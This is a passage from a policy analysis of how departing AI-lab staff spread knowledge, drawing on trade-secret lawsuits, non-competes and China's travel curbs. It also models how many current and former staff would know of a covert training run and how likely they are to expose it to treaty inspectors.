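| Scale | chips, length of the run, parameters, tokens | full logs of the run |
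| Methods that worked | the idea and roughly how to apply it | the code and exact settings |
| Methods that failed | what the team tried and why it stopped | the results of each test |
| Training data | the kinds of source and rough proportions | the text itself |
| The model | what it could do | the parameters |

Knowledge of what failed may be the most useful thing a new employee brings, because laboratories seldom publish their failures. If a recruit from a rival had told Hugging Face which half of its tests for SmolLM3 to skip, the three-month project might have saved two weeks and up to 80,000 GPU-hours, worth about $160,000 at $2 an hour. The saving depends on the same things failing at both laboratories, which may not happen if they use different data or a different design.

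When a laboratory publishes less of its research, staff who leave take more unpublished knowledge with them. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive ones. A researcher who resigned during an embargo would know results that nobody outside DeepMind could read yet. Zeki's researchers think the new rules may also have made DeepMind less attractive to the people it wanted to keep.

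The left-hand side of the table usually gives an inspector enough to start with. An engineer who remembers that a hall held 16,000 chips and ran for ten weeks can expose a breach of a compute limit without taking any documents, though documents would help to prove it.

### What have the lawsuits shown?

Courts can trace files much more easily than what departing employees remember. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets, including by inducing an engineer, Xuechen Li, to take them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 (*OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, The Straits Times, 2026) and didn't allow xAI to amend its complaint again. xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

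The ruling leaves open whether departing engineers took secrets from xAI. Proving that they did would not have been enough for xAI to win, because it also had to connect OpenAI itself to the secrets. xAI still maintains that former employees took confidential information, and used that argument in August to oppose OpenAI's request for more than $1 million in legal fees (Clough, 2026, *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid*). The judge refused the request on 30 September. She found that xAI's allegations had fallen short but weren't "objectively specious" (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*).

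Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, concerns hardware products, not model training, but it deals more directly with what people say from memory. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is treating "ordinary job interviews" as theft.

At a hearing on 14 October, OpenAI agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, so the copies cover at most 3.5 per cent of them. Apple's lawyer said only a few of the former employees were to blame.

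OpenAI has made a similar accusation in return. It says that someone who moved from Apple to OpenAI and back sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says it has policies against using such information. If OpenAI's account is right, investigators can trace the files but would need witnesses to learn what the executives heard.

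### Does hiring a rival's researchers save time?

Hiring someone from a rival laboratory probably helps the new employer, but no public evidence shows by how much. The laboratories pay experienced people so much that they clearly value them highly. Lambert's rule of thumb about repeating well-documented work suggests that someone who remembers the recipe could save a rival a lot of effort. Neither the pay nor the rule of thumb measures what happened after a particular person moved.

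Thinking Machines had about 20 people from OpenAI and $2 billion in funding, but in roughly its first year it launched only one product, Tinker, which helps customers adapt existing language models. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, hadn't released any product by the time Verdict described both companies. Knowing how OpenAI trained its models evidently didn't let these teams catch up quickly, though both lacked a large laboratory's staff and years of accumulated infrastructure, and start-ups can have other reasons for not releasing a model.

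Anthropic looks like the opposite case, since it attracts more people from DeepMind than anyone else does and its models have been improving faster. But if METR is right that AI itself caused most of the speed-up, hiring can explain only a small part of it.

A laboratory can also catch up without hiring from its competitors, by copying published methods, as Moonshot did from DeepSeek, or by training on the answers of a rival's model. Two teams may discover the same thing independently. A fair test would compare how long a laboratory took to solve a problem before and after it hired someone who had already solved it elsewhere. Only the laboratories have the records to do that.

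### What slows the spread?

Fortune (2025) reports that laboratories use strict non-compete agreements, which bar former employees from joining a competitor for a period. California enforces almost none of these agreements, so they matter more to laboratories elsewhere, such as DeepMind in London. A long notice period can have the same effect if the employer keeps the person away from current work.

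Even a short delay before a researcher can join a competitor can help protect secrets when a field moves this fast. If one laboratory led another by seven months, a researcher who had to wait a year would bring methods her new employer had probably already found. The delay would protect a commercial secret much better than a covert run, because revealing that a government broke a treaty would be just as damaging a year later.

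Pay can lead people to leave or to stay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers in 2025 because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and he says most people stayed anyway. Shares in a company that is about to go public attract new staff and give existing staff a reason to delay leaving. That reason weakens once employees can sell their shares, so departures from Anthropic may rise after its share sale.

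Axios reports that researchers also care about access to chips, influence over what the company builds and the freedom to choose their approach. Some think their skills will be worth less once AI automates more of the research, which gives them a reason to take a high offer now. Weng said being a co-founder was affecting her health, and a pay rise can't do much about that.

Since early 2026, China has required some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority, and those chosen include founders, researchers and executives. Previously, some engineers had to report their travel plans but didn't need approval. The article's sources are anonymous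 and couldn't say how many people the rule covers.

In September the government extended the rule to the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by InternetUA (2026). Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China has been good at bringing its AI talent home, but "it now seems these might be one way journeys".

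The Chinese government's travel restrictions appear to be aimed at stopping technology from leaking, and nothing suggests that they are meant to hide a training run, but they would affect a potential whistleblower in much the same way. The asylum offered in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is little use to someone who can't leave the country. A researcher who gets permission to travel may have to leave her family behind, and she would know what could happen to them if she talked.

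### Counting everyone who has ever known

The sum behind the figure of 290 is simple. If a team has *N* members who know the secret, and a share *a* of them leaves each year, it needs *Na* replacements a year to stay the same size. After *t* years, the number of people who have ever known is about

*N* + *Nat* = *N*(1 + *at*)

| Yearly departure rate | After one year | After three years | After five years |
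|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 206 | 218 | 230 |
| 10% | 220 | 260 | 300 |
| 15% | 230 | 290 | 350 |
| 20% | 240 | 320 | 400 |

The table starts with 200 people. The formula assumes that every replacement is new and learns as much as the person who left. It overestimates the total if former employees come back, as several did at OpenAI, or if the organisers tell newcomers less. With 15 per cent turnover a year, the number of people who might know the scale of a run would rise from between 22 and 74 to between 32 and 107 after three years.

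If a team grows steadily from 200 to 400 people over three years, it averages 300 members and loses 45 a year. By the end, 400 current and 135 former members know the secret, or 535 people in all.

A covert project would probably have a lower departure rate than an ordinary laboratory. Its organisers would choose people for their loyalty and could forbid them to resign or go abroad. Competitors couldn't easily recruit its staff, because nobody outside would know who they were or what they had done. Some people would still leave because they fell ill, retired or lost the trust of their superiors. A project that kept everyone for years would also keep any member who came to regret joining, and that person might be more dangerous inside the project than after leaving it.

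### Why former staff are easier to reach

An inspector can telephone a former employee without the employer's help, whereas the visits that Baker and colleagues propose would need it. The former employee may live in another country or work for a company with no reason to protect her old employer. Zeki used only public information to find out where people who left DeepMind had gone, and an inspector could do the same for any laboratory whose staff have public profiles.

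Former employees have less to lose by speaking out, since their old employer can't dismiss them or watch them at work. Some do so unprompted. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Fortune (2026) reports that dissenting staff are asking former colleagues to reconsider their work. These warnings concern the dangers of AI in general. Someone willing to give them in public might not reveal a state secret, for which the punishment would be far worse.

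The difference matters even if it is small for any one person. Suppose each current member of a covert project has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it and each former member has a 1 per cent chance. With 200 current members and no former ones, the chance of exposure is 18 per cent. Adding 90 former members raises it to 67 per cent. If the organisers kept departures down to 3 per cent a year, there would be only 18 former members after three years, and the chance would be 32 per cent. Both probabilities are guesses, but the example shows why a government with a secret training run would work hard to stop people from leaving and keep watching those who did.

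Former staff also have weaknesses as witnesses. Their knowledge ends on the day they leave, so they can't say whether a training run is still going or where the chips are now. An employee who left on bad terms may exaggerate, and one who works for a rival may have a commercial reason to accuse her old employer. An inspector would want to hear the same account from two people who left at different times, or to check it against physical evidence, such as the building's electricity use during the months in question.
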